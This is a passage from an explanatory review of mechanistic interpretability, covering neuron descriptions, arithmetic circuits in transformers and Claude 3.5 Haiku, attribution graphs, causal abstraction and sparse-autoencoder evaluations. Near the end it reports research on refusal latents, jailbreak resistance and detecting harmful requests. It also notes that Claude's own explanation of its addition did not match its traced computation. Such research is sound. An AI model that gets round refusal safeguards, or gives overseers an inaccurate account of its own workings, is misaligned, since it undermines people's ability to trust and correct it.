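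The 1% figure still depends on what counts as one concept. "John" is one word, but it can refer to the author of a Gospel or to a password cracker. If concepts were counted by what the word refers to, the neuron might represent two. The Jacobian lens is biased towards counting by word because it translates every direction into word-pieces from a fixed list.

The effect of w could also change from layer to layer, and then no single description of the output would be right. To check this, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers. The outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the network, which addresses the older concern that layers cannot share a common set of descriptions.

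Shone and Dunlap selected individual neurons using the examples that activated them most strongly, automated descriptions and the neurons' outputs, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but generally better than searches based on keywords or similarity. The descriptions therefore contain useful information about a human category.

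### How well descriptions predict neurons

Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them, then tested the descriptions in several ways. In one test, a language model given only a description could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron. But the comparison passages were random text, so a description can do very well on this test and still be far too broad, as when a Colorado neuron is described as "US states".

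The simulation test is harder to pass. Switching off a neuron makes the network's predictions worse, so the researchers replaced its real activations with ones that a language model had predicted from the neuron's description, one word-piece at a time, and measured how much of the damage this undid. In the range where the neuron fires strongly, the predicted activations undid 73% of the most that a simulation could undo. For example, if switching off the neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and a simulation could undo at most 0.008 of that, a score of 73% would mean undoing about 0.006.

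A description that is too broad would tend to score badly on this test. If the description were "US states", for example, the simulated neuron would fire on Utah and Wyoming and push the network towards Colorado at the wrong times. The 73% is therefore better evidence than the 95% that the descriptions capture what the neurons do. But it does not cover weak activations, and it leaves about a quarter of the recoverable damage unexplained.

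Language models also used the descriptions to write new passages, and these activated neurons more strongly than any text in a collection of 10 billion word-pieces. This confirms that the descriptions identify something that strongly activates the neurons. It doesn't show that the descriptions are complete, because a description of the Colorado neuron could pass this test without mentioning tornadoes.

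### How many neurons matter at once

Tigges and colleagues found that most of a neuron's influence came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of activations, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. The cut-off for counting only strong activations therefore has a basis in how the network behaves.

The figure of 92.2% applies to only some of the neurons. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so its layers contain many small MLPs, called experts. A router chooses a few experts for each word-piece, and one shared expert is always on. inneratom-ai (2026) explains in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and left the shared expert untouched. Counting the shared expert, they kept about 18% of the active neurons. When inneratom-ai ranked all the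 neurons together, the model needed 12% of them to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss.

The same test on 23 open models gave a mixed picture. Within each of four families of ordinary, non-expert models, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, but a larger number:

| Family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per word-piece |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
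| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold. Even if every neuron in the largest model had a perfect description, fully explaining one prediction could involve 286,000 of them.

The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert only certain kinds of word-piece, that expert's neurons have few chances to respond to anything else. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the word-pieces with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those models therefore came from the sorting. This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice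 of expert depends much less on the word-piece.

Narrow tasks need far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses a verb that agrees with its subject. In "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the next word should be "have" and not "has". They looked for a small set of neurons, a circuit, that could make this choice when every other neuron was held at its average activation. They measured success as

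faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_none) / (m_full − m_none)

where m is how far the model's score for the correct verb exceeds its score for the wrong one, using the circuit, no neurons or the full model. If the lead were 5 in the full model, 1 with every neuron held at its average and 4.6 with the circuit, faithfulness would be 3.6/4, or 0.9.

About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Circuits made of neurons were about as small as circuits made of SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because the comparisons used the output of the whole MLP, where each number combines contributions from many neurons. Using the neurons' own activations made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of estimating each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

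The two counts differ so much because they measure different things. Arora and colleagues count the neurons that explain a choice between two forms of a verb in simple sentences. The count by inneratom-ai covers everything that affects the model's predictions of the next word, including topic, style and spelling. The neurons in a small circuit also need not match human concepts, since a task could depend on 100 neurons that nobody can describe. Arora and colleagues do give an example with neurons that people can understand. Llama used small groups of neurons for intermediate steps in naming the capital of the state that a city is in, such as finding the state, and changing their activations changed the answer.

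### What the audits leave out

The results of these audits depend on which texts researchers use, and testingthewaters argues that an explanation is most valuable when it predicts behaviour in unfamiliar situations. The proposed tests include patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, nonsense strings, rare word-pieces that cause strange behaviour, system prompts, and attempts to bypass safeguards. A neuron with one clear job in ordinary text could have another in these cases, so including them could lower the share of neurons with one job, even with the same cut-off and definition of a job.

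Other researchers doubt that describing neurons makes complex behaviour much easier to understand. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports several reactions to Cammarata's essay. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

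Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because Hilton's concerns how much of a model's workings people understand, while Cammarata's is the share of neuron poles with one main job. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so people could describe them individually, but no single neuron contained the fact.

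## Computations traced step by step: the case of arithmetic

Descriptions of single parts leave out how the parts work together. Arithmetic is a good task for studying this because people can write down the method they learned at school and compare it with a network's steps. They can also calculate the right answer for every input.

### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around at some number p, as the hours on a clock wrap around at 12. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do this with p = 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually answered nearly all the others correctly. They then used its weights and activations to work out its method.

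The network turns each number into an angle. For a whole number k, the frequency, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/p, which the network stores as a cosine and a sine. It combines the angles A and B of the two numbers by multiplying and adding:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B

It then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

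which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer, because a + b − c is then 0 or p.

Take 5 + 4 with p = 7 and k = 1, so that each step is a seventh of a turn. The number 5 has a cosine of −0.2225 and a sine of −0.9749, and 4 has a cosine of −0.9010 and a sine of −0.4339. The two formulas give a cosine of −0.2225 and a sine of 0.9749 for the sum. That is the position of 2, which is what remains of 9 after subtracting 7. The scores are:

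| Possible answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score with k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Total for k = 1, 2 and 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Using several frequencies widens the gap between the right answer's score and those of the wrong answers. With p = 113 and only one frequency, the closest wrong answers would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

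The evidence for this account is unusually strong. Scores of this form explained 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Removing any of the five frequencies from the outputs made performance much worse, while removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%. For 433 of the 512 neurons, the researchers could replace the activation with a simple formula in sines and cosines at one frequency without changing accuracy.

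Anyone who can read a clock has the concept of adding by turning, but the network's circles arrange the numbers in a less familiar order. At frequency 14, the number 8 lies next to 0, because 8 × 14 is 112, one short of the 113 that makes a full turn. A part that tracked the cosine of the sum at this frequency would respond most strongly to sums of 0, 8, 105, 16 and 97. Someone who saw only those examples might well think the part responded to unrelated numbers, although the cosine formula predicts its activity at every sum.

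### A different method on the same circle

Networks with nearly the same design can learn different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) compared a standard one-layer transformer with one whose attention was constant, using p = 59 for both. The standard network used the method above, which they call the Clock. The other used a method they call the Pizza and describe as "less intuitive, but comprehensible".

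The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. In the earlier example, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies in the direction of 4.5 steps, and doubling that angle gives 9 steps, the position of the sum. The score for an answer c becomes

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For 5 + 4 it is 0.90, but for 5 + 2 it is 0.22, because 5 and 2 are almost opposite each other, so their midpoint is close to the centre. The right answer gets a lower score when the two numbers are far apart on the circle, whereas with the Clock it always scores 1. Zhong and colleagues found this pattern in the network with constant attention. When they kept one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the network's outputs, and the Clock formula explained about 75%.

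Both networks placed numbers on circles. A researcher who found only the circles would have identified a real part of each network but would not know which method each network used.

The two methods are more alike when described in less detail. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are versions of one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under this theorem, a number can be identified from its remainders. For example, 17 is the only number below 35 that leaves 2 when divided by 5 and 3 when divided by 7. On this view, each frequency narrows down the answer much as a remainder does. The basic method also appears outside language-like tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric identities in an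 image generator that adds numbers presented as pictures.

### Attribution graphs

A large language model does far more than add, so researchers need a way to pick out the steps that matter for one answer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, do this with attribution graphs, which they build as follows:

1. They train a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input. In their cross-layer version, each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
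2. They put the transcoder in place of the MLPs. The result is a replacement model, made of latents that people can more easily describe.
3. For the prompt under study, they add error terms to make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong, and they fix the attention patterns at their original values. The replacement now gives exactly the original output on that prompt.
4. They draw a graph whose nodes are the active latents, the input word-pieces, the error terms and the possible outputs. The strength of a link is the activation at its start multiplied by the weight connecting it to its end.
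5. They remove the least influential nodes and links, and group the remaining latents by hand.

Suppose one latent has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a later latent, and another contributes −0.5 to it. The later latent receives 1.2 − 0.5 = 0.7, and it fires if that exceeds its threshold. Holding the attention patterns fixed lets the contributions add up this simply, but it also prevents the graph from explaining why the model moved information from one position to another.

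Without the error terms, the replacement is much less accurate. For a small 18-layer model, the replacement built with the largest transcoder had the same most likely word-piece as the original on only half of the test prompts. An error term has no incoming links, so any computation it contains remains unexplained. Separate tests that intervene on the original model are needed to check whether the replacement works in the same way.

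Researchers bring in human categories mainly in the fifth step, when they label the latents and group them. This is less of a problem for arithmetic, because Ameisen and colleagues could plot a latent's activity for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The grid fully describes the latent's activity on those prompts, whether or not anyone can put the pattern into words.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

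Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model, completes "36+59=". The graph contained two main routes to the answer. In the first, which estimated the size of the sum, latents for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 led to a latent for sums near 92. The second determined the last digit, and in it a latent for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 led to a latent for sums that end in 5.

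Neither route gives the answer alone, but the two together do. Any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the estimate places the sum between 88 and 97, for example, the sum must be 95. No separate step is needed to carry a 1 from the ones column to the tens.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the account by reversing the sign of groups of latents in the original model. Reversing the latents for "ends in 6" disrupted the last-digit route and left the size estimate mostly intact. The model then answered 98, as if both last digits were 9. Reversing "ends in 9" gave 91, although two last digits of 6 would have given 92. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the two routes than for the exact interpretation of every latent.

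The last-digit latent also fired on texts that do not look like arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped the model predict the year 1995. Since the journal's first volume appeared in 1960, adding the volume number to 1959 gives the year. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the latent with the one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year became 1998. The original latent also fired on tables of astronomical measurements, where the model had to add a duration to a starting time.

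This step looks like a match with a human concept, since people also memorise that 6 + 9 ends in 5, but the architecture may have made such a step necessary. A latent in the transcoder adds a contribution from the first number to one from the second, then applies a threshold. Its totals for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 must therefore add up to the same amount as its totals for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the latent is above its threshold for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be above it for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. No latent can therefore detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two numbers, and Ameisen and colleagues regard the lookup latents as the intermediate step that this limit requires.

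When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1, then adding the tens. They traced the answer 95 in this longer conversation and found the same latents as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to describe addition from explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process. The trace matched the human method only partly, so a researcher who relied on the model's own account would have overestimated the match.

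The traced method differs from the one people teach, but that does not prove that people add differently in their heads. Anthropic points out that even neuroscientists do not know all the details of how human brains work. Someone who answers 95 at once might also combine a rough estimate of the sum with its last digit, and then report the school method because that is the one they can explain.

### Numbers on a helix

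Attribution graphs depend on a transcoder, but other researchers have looked for geometry directly in the activations. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B add numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. As a increases, the modelled activation moves along a line while going round four circles at once, one for each value of T. With only one circle, the path would be a helix.

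The circles allow the model to add by turning. These are the angles for 36 + 59:

| Period T | 36 | 59 | Total, less full turns | 95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | 180° |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | 0° |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | 180° |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 342° |

Period 2 distinguishes odd from even, period 10 gives the last digit, and period 100 gives the approximate size. This fits the two routes in Claude, although the researchers used different methods on different models.

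To check that the helix mattered, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation for that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the actual activation for the right number and 6.13 for a general-purpose summary with the same number of dimensions. But the helix did worse than the general-purpose summary on three of five other tasks, including integer division, so it probably does not capture everything the model represents about numbers.

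Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that later layers contained a helix for the sum, but they could not isolate how the model produced it from the helices for the two numbers being added. They had also chosen period 100 partly because people count in tens, so some of the match with human notation could have come from their assumptions.

### Six months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) partly fills both gaps. The study tested Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama arranges the months in a circle, much as it does the days of the week, so it might find the answer by starting at August and moving six places round.

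When asked which month is six months after August, Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues showed this by transferring activations between prompts. When they moved the relevant part of the activation for "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved the corresponding part from the August question into an ordinary sum, the model tended to answer 14, sometimes 114, and never a month. At the position where the model answers, a circular representation of the months appeared only several layers after the addition.

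Most of the adding in the key layer came from 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the total. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the others in that layer cut it only to 86%. The neurons formed groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The researchers had searched every whole-number period up to 150, so they had not simply assumed that the periods would be related to ten. Many of the neurons used their gate for one number and their "up" input for the other. A gated neuron multiplies these two signals, so it can supply the kind of product used in the trigonometric formulas.

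The result confirms that Llama uses periodic representations to add, but it also shows that we cannot infer the model's method from its circular arrangement of the months. Feucht and colleagues do not explain how the model turns 14 into February, and their account covers one model and three kinds of cycle. The model's use of base 10 may come from the way people write numbers. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports periodic structure across language models generally, but in models trained only on addition, whether this structure emerged depended on how the developers split numbers into tokens.

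Longer sums show something closer to the school method. *Close enough?* (2026), a paper on multiplication errors, describes earlier work that found separate circuits for units, tens and hundreds, even in some models that receive a three-digit number as a single word-piece. Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers. Its activations contained the sum of each column and something like a carry, but the carry was graded. They define it at each position as

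carry potential = (next column's sum)/10 + (following column's sum)/100 + …

For the hundreds digit of 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11, so the potential is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51. Rounding down gives the ordinary carry of 1. If the potential were 1.98, a small error could push it past 2 and make the digit too high by one. This would explain why the model's mistakes were often off by one and clustered near such thresholds. The evidence comes largely from probes and maps of the activations, so it is weaker evidence of what the model uses than the evidence for the 28 neurons.

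### Understandable steps and familiar steps

A step is understandable if a trained person can state it precisely and predict its results. It is familiar if people use it for the task. The steps found in arithmetic are all understandable, but they differ in how familiar they are:

| Step in a network | Closest concept people use when adding |
|---|---|
| 6 + 9 ends in 5 | The same fact from the addition table |
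| The sum is near 92 | A rough estimate, which the school method does not need |
| A carry potential of 1.51 | A carry, but always a whole number |
| An angle with period 5 | None |
| The midpoint of two numbers on a circle | None |

Whether Llama's method resembles a human one also depends on the level of detail. A person might well convert August to 8, add 6 and convert the result back, as Llama does, but nobody adds 8 and 6 by combining angles with periods of 2, 5 and 10.

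Other evidence suggests that models store problems in a familiar structure. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) approximated activations with a formula that pairs each item with its role. In "4 − 7", for example, 4 is paired with the role of first number. When they replaced the original activations with the formula's output, the models' behaviour changed little in arithmetic, logic, code and language. This supports a match between what the models store and the symbols people write, but a model could store "4 − 7" in this form and still calculate the answer in an unfamiliar way.

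The arithmetic results weakly support the conjecture that networks have few important alien concepts, because the unfamiliar steps used mathematics that people already knew. But researchers chose arithmetic partly because its mathematics is well understood, so it is a poor sample of what networks do.

### Tasks without an exact theory

The strongest evidence in arithmetic comes from comparing a network with a formula over every possible input. Most tasks have neither such a formula nor a complete list of inputs. Even within mathematics, *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) notes that the Fourier account is specific to modular addition. Nanda and colleagues also warn that their analysis took a lot of manual work on a small network with one task.

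Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a pregnant patient with high blood pressure, a headache and pain in the upper abdomen, and asked which other symptom to check. Latents for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active even though the prompt didn't contain the word. Suppressing them changed the model's most likely suggestion from visual disturbances to decreased appetite, a symptom that fits another diagnosis the model had represented. This is good evidence that the model used a familiar medical concept.

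Finding some familiar steps is not evidence that the rest of the computation was familiar. In another case, the model suggested asking about chest pain, and the researchers could not tell from the graph whether it had compared how likely that symptom was under two diagnoses. They suspect that the model generally uses many rules of thumb at once, some more medically sound than others. They have no equivalent of the 10,000-sum grid to show what an unlabelled latent does in every case. An unfamiliar step could easily remain in an error term or among the latents nobody could name.

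The published cases probably also favour steps that are easy to recognise. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs captured only a small part of the mechanism.

Another approach starts with a known algorithm instead of looking for one after training. Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues (2026), in *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks*, built a classifier for image textures whose initial weights carried out a specified statistical procedure. They then limited how far the weights could move during training, so that the original explanation would still roughly apply. This method requires knowing a suitable procedure in advance, and it cannot explain a language model already trained in the usual way.

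## Interventions that test whether a part does what its label says

A latent that fires whenever a language model refuses a request may not help cause the refusal. For example, an earlier layer might detect violent language, which activates the latent and separately causes the refusal. Switching off the latent would then not stop the model from refusing, even though the latent predicts refusals well.

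*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal claims to sort out what different experiments support. If activations predict refusals, this shows only that the two are correlated. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they affect refusal on the prompts tested. The model may still have other mechanisms for refusing, and the result may not hold for new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safeguards). By this standard, an SAE's reconstruction error and description scores are evidence of correlation only, although researchers often write as if they had shown what a part does.

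### Ablation, steering and interchange

Ablation removes a part by setting its activation to zero or to its average over many inputs. If the output changes, the network was using the part, but the change does not show what the part represents, since the output may depend on it for reasons unrelated to its label. Ablating a part that matters can also leave the output unchanged if another part compensates for the loss.

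To steer a model, a researcher adds a multiple of the part's direction w to the activation h, giving h + αw, or fixes a latent at a high value, then checks whether the output shifts towards the labelled concept. The change may have to be much larger than any that occurs naturally. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, call steering an exercise in "controlled damage". *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, for example, reports that amplifying refusal latents made a model more resistant to jailbreaks but lowered its performance on several benchmarks, even with safe inputs. Either those latents do more than the word "refusal" suggests, or strong amplification disrupts other computations.

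In an interchange, the researcher runs the network on two inputs, a base and a source, then copies the part's value from the source run into the base run and lets the later layers finish. The network produced the copied value itself, so the value is less likely to be abnormal. The researcher can also use the label to predict which answer the network should now give, which is a stricter test than checking whether the answer changes at all. Feucht and colleagues used this kind of test when they moved activations between sums and questions about months.

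### An interchange on a two-step question

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, trained a small network on a two-step task. The input is two pairs of items, where each item is a list of four numbers. The first step is to check whether the items in each pair match, and the second is to check whether the two results are the same. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. If letters stand for the lists, the answer for A A B C is "no" because only the first pair matches.

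Suppose a researcher finds a part and labels it "the first pair matches". A rival label is "the identity of the first item". With A A B C as the base, the two labels make these predictions:

| Source | If the part holds "the first pair matches" | If the part holds the first item |
|---|---|---|
| D E F F | The first pair no longer counts as a match, so the answer becomes "yes" | The network works on D A B C, so the answer becomes "yes" |
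| D D F G | The first pair still counts as a match, so the answer stays "no" | The network works on D A B C, so the answer becomes "yes" |

Under either label, the interchange with D E F F should change the answer, so it cannot distinguish them. With D D F G, the two labels imply different answers. If the answer stays "no", the part does not carry the first item in a form that later layers use. Ablation could not have shown this, because removing either kind of part would damage the network's answers.

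### When an algorithm correctly summarises a network

Causal abstraction extends this test from a single part to a whole explanation. The researcher writes an algorithm with named variables, such as "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches", and assigns a part of the network to each. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on its variables always gives the same answer as intervening on the corresponding parts. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of interchanges on which the algorithm and the network give the same answer. If the network answered "yes" to both interchanges in the table, the label "the first pair matches" would score 50% and the rival label 100%.

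A variable may be spread over many neurons, so the researcher needs an alignment map, a reversible function φ that rewrites a layer's activations as an equally long list of new numbers. Some of those numbers belong to each variable. An interchange then has three steps:

1. Compute φ(base) and φ(source).
2. In φ(base), replace the numbers that belong to the variable with those from φ(source).
3. Apply φ in reverse to turn the result back into activations, and run the rest of the network.

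In distributed alignment search, the standard method, φ is essentially a rotation, so each variable corresponds to a set of directions. Training adjusts only the rotation, not the network's weights, so that the network's answers after interchanges match the algorithm's as often as possible.

### Almost any algorithm fits almost any network

Nothing in the definition requires φ to be a rotation. Sutter and colleagues proved that if φ can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, at least for interchanges whose values come from real inputs. The proof relies on five assumptions:

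- The possible inputs would fit on one list, even an infinite one, as texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible answer.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

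Roughly, the proof works because φ, rather than the network, can carry out the algorithm. Since no layer loses information, φ can identify the whole input from the activations and calculate whether the first pair matches, even if the network never did. Since every answer is reachable, the inverse of φ can turn the altered numbers into activations that make the later layers give the answer the algorithm requires, so the interchange succeeds.

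The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that, with unlimited numerical precision, transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the assumption about preserving information. The proof guarantees only that a suitable map exists, so they also tested whether training could find one. On the pairs task, flexible maps reached over 80% agreement with a network whose weights were still random.

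The next test used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should end with "Juana". The algorithm had one variable, for the order of the two names. With flexible maps, it agreed perfectly with untrained Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. An untrained model cannot do this task, so these results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can.

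### Restricting the map

The natural reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. With rotations, agreement with the algorithm was nearly perfect only for the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and it rose roughly as that model learned the task. Sutter and colleagues thought this intuitively favoured linear maps but could not give a formal reason to prefer them. Agreement under rotations was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task, so even the rotations may have learned part of the task.

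Another safeguard is to test the map on new material. The flexible map failed when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. Such a test, combined with a comparison against untrained networks, would expose many false matches. It does not determine which maps to allow, because several maps of different complexity might pass.

That choice affects which concepts a researcher finds. In the third layer of the pairs network, rotations agreed with the algorithm much less often than in earlier layers, while flexible maps agreed almost perfectly in every layer. Whether that layer represents "the first pair matches" therefore depends on what counts as representing it. φ must leave the activations unchanged if only single neurons and groups of neurons count, but it can be a rotation if sets of directions count. Joshi and colleagues compare such choices to ways of examining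 two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

One argument for linear maps does not depend on human categories. Each neuron in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations, so it can immediately read a variable stored along a direction. A variable stored in a more complicated way needs further computation first, but later layers could do that computation, so a linear map might miss a variable the network uses. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case which kind of map to use.

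### SAEs against dictionaries of known concepts

Interventions also make it possible to compare SAE latents with directions built from concepts that researchers already know. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, used GPT-2 and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". Earlier research on this task had identified three things that GPT-2 uses: the name that appears once, the name that appears twice, and their order. The researchers approximated each activation as

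activation ≈ average + u(single name) + u(repeated name) + u(order)

where u(single name = Mary), for example, is the average activation over sentences with that value, minus the overall average. To change Mary to Alice, they subtracted the vector for Mary and added the one for Alice. An edit counted as correct if GPT-2 then predicted the same word as it did after a full interchange with the equivalent sentence about Alice.

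They then tried to make the same changes by removing one SAE latent and adding another, and measured how much of the activation each edit replaced. Without this measurement, an SAE with a separate latent for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 in all, could pass the test by replacing the whole activation, even though it had no latent for "Mary".

Ordinary ReLU SAEs did much worse than the dictionary. Top-K SAEs, and to a lesser extent gated SAEs (which decide separately whether a latent fires and how strongly), came close to it. They came closer when the researchers chose latents by how well they moved the activation towards its target than when the researchers chose those whose firing best matched the names. So the latents that best fit a label are not always the best for changing what the label describes.

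These good results came from SAEs trained only on sentences of this type. Ordinary SAEs trained on general text did even worse than those trained on the task. An SAE with random, frozen decoder directions also did significantly worse. But in the fact-editing tests by Korznikov and colleagues, an SAE whose decoder directions had to stay near random starting points did about as well as a fully trained one. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the three attributes for the comparison themselves, though the earlier causal evidence makes this choice less arbitrary than most.

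### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods for detecting and steering concepts in two layers of each of two Gemma 2 models, using 500 concepts taken from Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE latents. For detection, each method had to rank texts that contained a concept above texts that did not. For steering, the model had to follow an instruction unrelated to the concept while bringing the concept into its response. A language model rated each response from 0 to 2 on its use of the concept, how well it followed the instruction, and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0.

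| Method | Detection (guessing = 0.5) | Steering (maximum = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| SAE, latent chosen using labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE, latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. Wu and colleagues introduced ReFT-r1, which trains a single direction both to detect a concept and to steer the model's output toward it.

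The linear probe was almost the best detector but steered worse than the SAEs. Choosing SAE latents by using labelled texts, instead of by their descriptions, raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. So a better match with a concept did not give better control over it. The improvement in detection suggests that many of the original descriptions were poor. Wu and colleagues say these descriptions often focus too much on single word-pieces and miss more abstract concepts, which partly explains the SAEs' low scores.

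Jørgensen and Hansen tested this explanation by relabelling the latents. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched latents to tags using a version of F1. With the new labels, SAE steering in the larger Gemma model scored close to AxBench's result for LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning, but still below prompting. Poor labels therefore caused part of the SAEs' poor performance in AxBench.

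The two results concern different samples of latents. Jørgensen and Hansen kept at most the 50 best latent-tag pairs per forum, after a filter that favoured latents with a strong effect on the output. Dropping this filter made only a modest difference. Their experiment shows that some latents have the effect a good label describes, but not that a typical latent does. Prompting is also hard to beat, because developers train these models to follow instructions.

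### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful requests. They trained classifiers on Gemma 2 9B's activations for 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other datasets with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. The researchers expected classifiers based on a few SAE latents to perform better on the new prompts because they would be less able to pick up accidental patterns.

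Instead, an ordinary linear probe generalized better, scoring 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones, where guessing would score 0.5. No single latent could fit even the training data. Classifiers with about 20 latents handled familiar prompts almost perfectly but did distinctly worse on new ones, and further SAE training on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. The SAEs had also lost relevant information. A probe trained on their reconstructions scored about 0.05 lower on new prompts than one trained on the original activations, while the difference on familiar prompts was less than 0.002. Partly because of these results, the team reduced its work on SAEs.

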